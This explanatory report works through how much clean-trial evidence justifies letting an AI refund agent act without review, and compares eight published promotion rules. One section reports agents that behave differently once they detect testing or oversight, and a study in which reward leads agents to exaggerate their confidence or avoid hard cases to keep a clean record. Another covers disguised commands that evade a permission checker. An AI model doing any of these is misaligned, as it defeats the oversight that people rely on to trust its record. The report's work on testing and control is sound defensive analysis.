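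Suppose the shop is 90% confident beforehand that the agent fails on at most 0.1% of refunds, and it tolerates a failure rate of up to 1%. The table shows the method's results with and without a 1% chance of positive correlation.

| Clean refunds | Confidence if the trials are certainly independent | Confidence with a 1% suspicion of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 300 | 99.3% | 97.9% |
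| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 92.5% |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 37.9% |

The 1% suspicion hardly matters at first, but it eventually dominates as the clean record grows. In the worst case, the suspicion is that the agent is barely too unreliable to promote and that its trials all have the same outcome. Such an agent has a 99% chance of a clean record of any length. A good agent that fails 0.1% of the time has only a 0.7% chance of completing 5,000 refunds without an error, so a very long clean record fits the bad agent better than the good one.

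Salako and Zhao describe realistic situations in which an agent's trials would all appear to have the same outcome. The test cases may all happen to be easy, or the procedure for judging them may be unable to detect failures. In one of their examples, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure, and allowing a 0.35% chance that the test outcomes are positively correlated raises the 99% upper bound on its failure rate from 0.0047% to 10%.

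Confidence doesn't fall in this way if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults, though it still doesn't reach certainty. A few failures can also help, because they show that the procedure can detect failures, but it then takes many more clean trials to recover the lost confidence.

These worst-case results show that more trials of the same kind cannot remove every doubt, but they don't mean that the shop should trust its agent less after each clean refund. If 5,000 refunds in a row are clean, the shop should check that its clerks find planted errors and that the record includes difficult complaints before it collects another 5,000.

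### Whether software can have a failure rate

Some engineers reject the whole calculation because software does not fail at random. A metal part wears out at an unpredictable time, but an ordinary program that fails on a certain input will fail every time it receives that input in the same state. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program whose counter returns to zero after reaching 65,535. It runs correctly 65,535 times and then fails. Just before the failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.005%.

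Another of their examples is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

The usual reply is that the inputs are uncertain even if the program's response to them is not. Nobody knows when the next customer will write a complaint that the agent misreads. The failure rate therefore describes the software together with the inputs it receives. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Tudor (2015) agrees that the environment is "almost certainly random" but denies that this gives the software a reliability.

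Littlewood and Strigini call the leap-year case a textbook mistake, because anyone testing software that depends on the date has to sample all the dates on which it will run. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers the example of the counter by requiring a defined starting state for every trial. If engineers clear the memory before each run, the counter cannot carry over. Otherwise, the trials aren't independent and the formula doesn't apply.

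The reply is convincing for a system like the Sizewell B reactor's shutdown software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that demands on such a system may come a year apart, so one outcome is unlikely to affect the next. The reply also holds reasonably well for the refund agent, as long as the agent keeps no memory between conversations. If the shop lets it keep notes, an error in one conversation could affect hundreds of later ones.

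Unlike the programs in these examples, agents built on language models can respond differently to the same input. In the LEAF experiments, 10% of the repeated pairs for Opus and 28% for Sonnet had different outcomes, although the task and information were the same. The objection that software always responds identically is therefore weaker for AI agents. But most pairs matched, so much of the uncertainty is still about which cases the agent will meet.

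### Trials that differ from real use

If a system's failure rate depends on its inputs, the rate measured in trials holds only for similar inputs. Ladkin illustrates this with a manufacturer that tests its coins indoors, in summer and during office hours. A customer who plans to toss them outdoors in winter can reasonably ask whether the results still apply. The time of day should make no difference, but the wind might. Someone has to work out which conditions affect the outcome and check whether they are the same in use as in the trials.

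The most common difference is that the trials are easier. Suppose the agent gets 0.2% of simple complaints and 5% of difficult ones wrong. During the trial, the shop sends nearly all difficult complaints straight to staff, so difficult complaints make up only 2% of the agent's cases. Its failure rate is therefore 0.3%, which gives it a 41% chance of passing the 299-trial test. After promotion, the agent receives every complaint, 20% of which are difficult, and its failure rate rises to 1.16%.

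The shop can detect this by comparing the trials with its ordinary complaints, for example by type, amount and length of conversation. The simplest remedy is to pick trial cases at random from everything the agent would handle after promotion. If difficult complaints are rare, the shop should report their results separately. In the example, 299 trials would include about six difficult complaints, and six clean trials leave an upper bound of 39% on their failure rate.

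A random sample can miss rare conditions. A condition that affects one refund in 1,000, such as an order paid in two currencies, would be missing from 299 trials 74% of the time. At that frequency, it could add at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate. The danger is greater if the condition can suddenly become common, for example after a product recall. The shop should list such conditions and test them deliberately, but keep these tests out of the main count because they don't represent the normal mix of refunds.

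A poor test environment can also keep an agent from reaching the point where it might fail. In the experiment by Taneja and Weber described earlier, an agent attempted a forbidden action with 23 of 53 add-on skills. In a previous run with a poor environment, it had done so with only 4 of 54. They also selected the skills differently in the two runs, so the environment may not explain the whole difference. But in a pilot where commands had no effect, the agent again spent its turns checking its tools and never reached the installation step, where most forbidden actions occur. A developer should therefore record how many trials reached the point where the agent might fail, and count only those.

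### People who look for the failing case

Customers who want money they aren't owed may look for wordings that get it. Suppose one wording in 1,000 leads the agent to pay a refund it should refuse. If honest customers use such wordings only by chance, the agent fails on 0.1% of their requests. A fraudster who tries different wordings has an even chance of finding one that works within 693 attempts, and can then reuse it. The failure rate on that person's requests may approach 100%, even though the agent's clean record is accurate for ordinary customers.

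Taneja and Weber tested how well their permission software, which rates how dangerous each command is before an agent runs it, recognises dangerous commands that have been deliberately disguised. Using eight techniques, they rewrote dangerous commands in 59 ways that kept the same effect. The software recognised every command wrapped inside another command, but none of the three that downloaded a program and then ran it as a separate step. Its average recognition rate across the eight techniques was 52%. They warn that tests with ordinary agents cannot reveal this weakness, because ordinary agents don't try to disguise dangerous commands.

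The remedy is a separate test that rewards people who manage to defraud the agent. This test doesn't measure the failure rate in normal use, so the shop shouldn't average the two rates. A fixed limit on refunds per customer also helps, because it caps the loss from a wording that fools the agent every time.

### Situations that only arise after promotion

While clerks review each proposal, they stop the agent at its first mistake, so nobody sees how it would continue. After promotion, the agent has to work with the consequences of its own errors. LEAF suggests that agents handle this badly. Across the 13 tasks that tracked intermediate goals, 36% of Opus 5.5's attempts included undoing something it had already completed. The same happened in about half of the attempts by Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agents restored all the lost progress in at most a third of those attempts, because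 they rarely rechecked steps they had marked as finished.

A refund agent could similarly open the wrong order, refund it, change the stock count and tell the customer that everything is settled. In the trials, the same mistake would have been one rejected proposal. Customers may also make more doubtful claims once they learn that no person reads them. Neither shadow mode nor simulation can fully reproduce these effects. The shop can observe them only by removing review for a small number of refunds and checking the results afterwards, which is another reason to limit the first period of exposure.

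### Behaviour that depends on oversight

An agent may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is checking its work. In the AGENT-RISK experiments described earlier, agents gave up more often once they knew about a gate on their actions, so such a change need not be deliberate evasion.

If an agent recognises some trials as tests, the upper bound on its failure rate rises in the same way as it does for missed failures. If it recognises a share *r* of its trials and never fails in those, the true bound is the ordinary bound divided by 1 − *r*. At *r* = 80%, 299 clean trials support a bound of 5% instead of 1%. If the agent recognises every trial, the record gives no information about its behaviour in real use.

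The refund agent may not need to be very perceptive to do this. If the payment tool returns "awaiting approval" during the trial and "paid" after promotion, the agent can tell from any reply whether a clerk is involved. The shop should make the replies identical. After promotion, it should also check a random sample of refunds without marking them in any way the agent can see. If staff check one small refund in ten, they will have checked 299 in about 15 days. If they find no errors, the usual 1% bound applies to work without prior review.

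Training can worsen the problem if it rewards an agent for acting without approval. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that states its confidence before each action and may act alone if its stated confidence is high enough. The agent earns reward both for stating its confidence accurately and for actions that go ahead.

With the scoring rule they mainly use, a stated confidence of *s* costs the agent *c* × (*s* − *p*)² when its true chance of success is *p*. If it receives an extra reward *a* for reaching the approval threshold *t*, then exaggerating pays whenever

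*a* > *c* × (*t* − *p*)²

Suppose the threshold is 95%, *c* is 1 and *a* is 0.01. An agent with an 86% chance of success gains by claiming 95%, because it loses only 0.0081 by exaggerating, which is less than the reward of 0.01. At 84% it would lose 0.0121, so it does better to tell the truth. A smaller reward narrows the range in which exaggeration benefits the agent but never removes it.

The trilemma is that when some tasks are beyond an agent's reliable ability, it cannot fully achieve three goals at once: choosing the most useful action, stating its confidence accurately, and always acting without approval. It can ask for permission when unsure, exaggerate its confidence, or choose safer but less useful actions. Lovén and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions a sharp threshold is the overseer's best approval rule, so a more gradual rule would not solve the problem. Detecting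 an exaggeration takes at least on the order of 100 observations if it is ten percentage points and 10,000 if it is one point.

They tested these predictions in 540 variants of an experiment in which they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. The results agreed with all five hypotheses, and results from two other model families were similar. This supports the account of how such a reward distorts an agent's statements, but it doesn't show how often developers train agents with one.

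The shop's promotion test relies on clerks' judgements, so an agent cannot pass it simply by claiming to be confident. But it could improve its record by declining difficult complaints, which is a way of choosing safer but less useful actions. A clean record alongside a rising number of declined requests would be a sign of this. One remedy Lovén and colleagues propose is to separate roles. In the shop, a different system, with no reward for avoiding review, could estimate whether each refund is right and decide which ones go to a clerk.

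## Checking published promotion rules against the arithmetic

Four of eight published rules for giving AI agents more freedom set no minimum number of cases. The other four set minimums ranging from 12 to 250 cases. None of these minimums is enough to show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, even if the agent fails in none of the cases.

A promotion rule proves only as much as the weakest record that would pass it, so we check each rule by calculating the 95% upper bound on that record's failure rate. This calculation is generous to the rule because it assumes that trials are independent and that reviewers catch every failure.

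### Percentages without a sample size

The rule of thumb mentioned earlier lets an agent act alone once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that nine approvals in ten and ninety in a hundred give the same percentage with very different precision. At exactly 95% approval, the upper bound on the true rate of changed proposals is 21.6% after 20 proposals, 10.2% after 100 and 6.3% after 1,000. If every change corrects a real error, an agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong has a 39% chance of having at least 19 of 20 proposals approved unchanged.

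More trials lower the bound only towards 5%, which is still above the 4% failure rate at which unreviewed small refunds break even. The real rate may be lower if some of the changes were harmless edits.

Weber and Taneja, who also proposed the tiers for coding agents, propose a more elaborate rule in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026). They divide an agent's work on one skill into successive windows of *N* outputs. The agent moves up a level if people corrected a smaller share of outputs in the latest window than three windows earlier, that share is no higher than a fixed cap, and a person authorises the move. Where a validated quality score exists, enough outputs must also pass it.

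The published rule gives no value for *N* or the cap, so its upper bound can't be calculated. With no failures in a window of 20, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 13.9%. With no failures in a window of 300, it would be 1.0%.

Requiring the correction rate to fall adds little evidence. With windows of 50, an agent with a constant 10% error rate will do better than it did three windows earlier about 43% of the time by chance. The condition also blocks an agent that needed no corrections in either window, because its rate has not fallen. Anyone who adopted the rule would have to make an exception for clean records.

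Weber and Taneja recommend planting errors to detect inattentive reviewers. Their experiment used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and tested the quality scores, not the promotion rule.

*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) defines five levels of freedom for coding agents and the evidence each requires. At the fourth level, agents build on each other's work while people audit samples. For an agent to reach it, independent checks must support at least 95% of the tasks it reports as complete. In 45 real sessions, only 136 of 322 such tasks (42.2%) had a check between the last edit and the report.

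The target is therefore ambitious, but it has no minimum sample. If 306 of 322 tasks had checks, the agent would barely pass, and the upper bound on the share of tasks without a check would be 7.4%. The prototype records whether a check ran, not whether the work passed it, so this bound doesn't measure failures, and an agent could reach 95% with many faulty results. Khan and K S put recording the outcome first on their list of improvements. They also audited 30 pieces of work that the software had labelled as checked and found that 29 labels were right, so up to 14.9% of such labels could be wrong.

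### Rules that count cases

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* scores each agent from 0 to 100 over a window of its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. The top tier, which grants full access and audits actions only afterwards, starts at 91, but an agent must hold a score of at least 96 for a whole window to enter it.

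After 50 actions with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 5.8%. Requiring the agent to hold its score for a window could extend the record to as many as 99 actions, and the bound would fall to 3.0% if all of them were correct. But the score doesn't require a clean record. If accuracy is the percentage of tasks done correctly and the other four measures are perfect, an agent with seven errors in 50 scores 96.5, and the upper bound on its error rate is about 25%. The rule allows fewer errors when people review the proposals, because the share they reject also caps the safety measure. If they reject every wrong proposal, the agent can make at most four errors in 50.

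It takes even more errors for an agent to lose the top tier. Under the same assumptions, an agent with 17 errors in 50 still scores 91.5 and keeps full access. A separate safety floor can demote it at once, but a refund for the wrong amount does not necessarily count as a safety problem. Similarly, in Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a failed safety requirement blocks the whole claim.

The score also covers the agent as a whole, not each type of action separately. The shop's agent proposes about 211 actions a day, one of them a deletion, so roughly three windows in four would contain no deletion. The agent could therefore gain permission to delete accounts by handling small refunds well. The design does not specify who approves promotions, although separate AWS guidance classifies an increase in autonomy as a high-risk change that needs approval from a technical lead and a business owner.

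Adjudon's *Auto-Approval*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes a rule for skipping human review of familiar cases. The rule requires at least 50 observations, an approval rate of at least 95% and sign-off by two different people. Two rejections in 50 would meet the approval requirement, but the upper bound on the failure rate would be 12.1%. An agent that fails 10% of the time has an 11% chance of passing at that point, and it gets more chances later because the software keeps counting. The documentation gives the example of refunds under €50, which staff had approved 200 times. If they rejected none, the upper bound is 1.5%, so the evidence in the example is much stronger than the rule requires.

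The extreme case is *Earned Autonomy*, a hackathon project in which a customer-support agent can issue refunds on its own after passing 95% of at least 12 graded samples. With only 12 samples, the agent must pass all of them, because 11 out of 12 is 91.7%. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 22%.

Even that is optimistic, because a language model grades each conversation three times, once each for solving the problem, using the right tools and following policy, so four conversations supply all 12 samples. If we count them as four trials, the upper bound is 53%. An agent that mishandles one conversation in five would get through four without an error 41% of the time.

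### Rules from an industry body and a regulator

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), an open specification from an industry association, sets minimum periods instead of minimum sample sizes. Before an agent may act without approval, it must spend four weeks making recommendations, with over 95% accuracy and no critical incidents. The technical owner, the security team and the business owner must also agree. The framework lists customer refunds "within limits" as a suitable use.

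The strength of this evidence depends on how many actions the agent proposes. In four weeks, the shop's agent proposes 5,600 small refunds, 280 large ones and 28 deletions. If the shop applied the accuracy rule to each class, records that barely passed would leave upper bounds on the error rate of 5.5%, 7.3% and 16%, so deletions, the most harmful action, would be permitted on the least evidence. The next level requires eight more weeks, over 99% accuracy and approval from a risk committee, but even 56 deletions without an error would leave an upper bound of 5.2%.

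Utah regulators have approved a three-phase pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, physicians review the first 250 cases before the system may act alone.

Sources disagree on whether the threshold is 250 renewals per medication category or 250 patients. Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* report 250 renewals in each category, while *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) and Healthesystems describe the first 250 patients. In each category, 250 reviews with no errors would leave an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate. But 250 patients across about 190 drugs would average little more than one patient per drug.

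According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew in the first five months. Second reviewers settled many of the disagreements in the system's favour, which raised the figure to 97%. If 3% of 250 reviews, or seven or eight, ended in disagreement, the upper bound on the disagreement rate would be between 5% and 6%. Doctronic had earlier told regulators that its system matched physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Those cases involved a different task from renewing prescriptions, which is one reason not to count them towards the 250.

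The state has moved cautiously, and after seven months physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that several drugs were removed from the list over safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a second Utah pilot, in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. Physicians approve prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, check them afterwards up to the 500th, and then check a weekly sample. If no errors were found, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 3.0% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500.

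No major model developer or formal standards body appears to have published a minimum number of trials. A proposal submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, would score agents on five dimensions and require a person to approve wider authority, but it is only a draft. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* bases an agent's freedom on how reversible an action is, how much it can affect and which regulations apply. Few rules combine judgements about consequences with a required record, as Taneja and Weber's tiers do.

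### The eight rules compared

| Rule | Threshold | Minimum sample | Upper bound at 95% | Response to failures | Who authorises | Does the threshold rise with the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | Correction rate falling and below a cap | Not published | Cannot be calculated | Automatic demotion above a set correction rate | A person | No |
| 95% rule of thumb | 95% approved unchanged | None | 21.6% at 19 of 20; 10.2% at 95 of 100 | Each one lowers the percentage | Not specified | No, but irreversible actions always need approval |
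| Khan and K S | 95% of completed tasks checked | None | 7.4% unchecked at 306 of 322 | Automatic demotion when a measure passes its limit | Not specified | Higher levels need more evidence |
| AWS | Score of 96 | 50 actions | 5.8% if clean; 25% with seven errors | Demotion at 91 or below the safety floor | Not specified | No, one score covers all actions |
| Adjudon | 95% approved | 50 observations | 5.8% if clean; 12.1% with two rejections | Each one lowers the percentage; renewal every 90 days | Two people | No, but blocked actions stay blocked |
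| *Earned Autonomy* | 95% of grades | 12 grades | 22%; 53% if four conversations | Immediate demotion | A person | No, but cancellations start blocked |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Over 95% accuracy | Four weeks | 5.5% for small refunds; 16% for deletions | A critical incident bars promotion | Technical, security and business owners | Rises to 99% at the next level |
| Utah's Doctronic pilot | Physician review of the first cases | 250 | 1.2% if clean | Removal of drugs from the list | State regulator approved the plan | Riskier drugs excluded |

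### When a small sample is enough

A low threshold can be reasonable if the promotion is easy to reverse. When errors do little harm and someone keeps looking for them, an agent can build most of its record after promotion. Several of these designs include the necessary controls. For example, AWS describes both an emergency stop that typically blocks every tool within seconds and test cases with known answers hidden in the agent's normal work.

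Suppose the shop lets the agent pay small refunds after only 12 clean trials. Clerks then do same-day checks on a random tenth of the payments, the share Doctronic plans for its second phase. If they find even one error, the agent goes back to full review.

Clerks check one wrong refund in ten, so the agent pays ten wrong refunds on average before they catch one. This average doesn't depend on the agent's failure rate, because a worse agent reaches its tenth error sooner. The average loss is therefore $500, while the savings depend on how long the agent lasts. The savings in the table are $2 for each review avoided, minus the cost of the checks.

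| True failure rate | Chance of 12 clean trials | Average refunds before withdrawal | Review costs saved | Wrong refunds | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 1,000 | $1,800 | $500 | $1,300 gained |
| 3.6% | 64% | 278 | $500 | $500 | Break-even |
| 10% | 28% | 100 | $180 | $500 | $320 lost |
| 20% | 7% | 50 | $90 | $500 | $410 lost |

The shop risks a few hundred dollars on a bad agent and gains more than a thousand from a good one. The loss can be larger, because about one time in twenty the agent pays at least 29 wrong refunds before a check finds one. More than half the time, the agent with the 1% failure rate would fail the 74-trial test that the 4% limit requires.

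The average number of errors before withdrawal is one divided by the product of the share of actions checked and the share of errors that a check catches. *Earned Autonomy* grades every conversation, so a grader that caught half the errors would stop the agent after two on average. That makes its 12-sample rule less risky than the upper bound suggests. But if the grader misreads a policy in the same way as the agent, it will never catch the errors that result.

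The defence fails when errors appear late. If the shop learns only after 30 days that customers never returned their goods, a same-day check finds nothing. Twelve clean trials can't rule out a 22% failure rate, and at that rate the agent would pay about 1,320 wrong refunds in those 30 days, or $66,000. A stored record of the earlier state, which AWS recommends for recovery, can restore a database entry but can't recover money that a customer has spent.

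The defence also fails if the agent can quickly earn its permission back. If the counter resets after each failure, an agent that gets 10% of refunds wrong needs only about 25 trials, or three hours, to produce 12 clean ones in a row. It then loses another $320 on average before the next withdrawal. Repeating this cycle would cost the shop about $510 a day more than reviewing every refund. The agent should have to pass a much longer test after a withdrawal.

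Periodic renewal is too slow to replace daily checks. In the 90 days that Adjudon allows between renewals, the shop's agent would handle 18,000 small refunds. If it got 5% wrong and nobody paused it, the errors would cost $45,000, more than the $36,000 saved on reviews.

Fraud can also cause large losses before the checks detect it. If a group of customers finds a wording that gets false claims approved and submits 1,000 claims overnight, the agent could pay out $50,000 before a clerk arrives in the morning. A daily limit on unreviewed refunds would limit the loss. With a limit of 20 a day for the first 30 days, even an agent with a 22% failure rate would pay only about 132 wrong refunds, or $6,600, before late complaints start to arrive.

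For small refunds, though, the shop has little reason to stop at 12 trials, because continuing to 74 costs $124 in reviews and takes less than eight hours. With account deletions, an error does too much harm for the shop to learn from mistakes after promotion.
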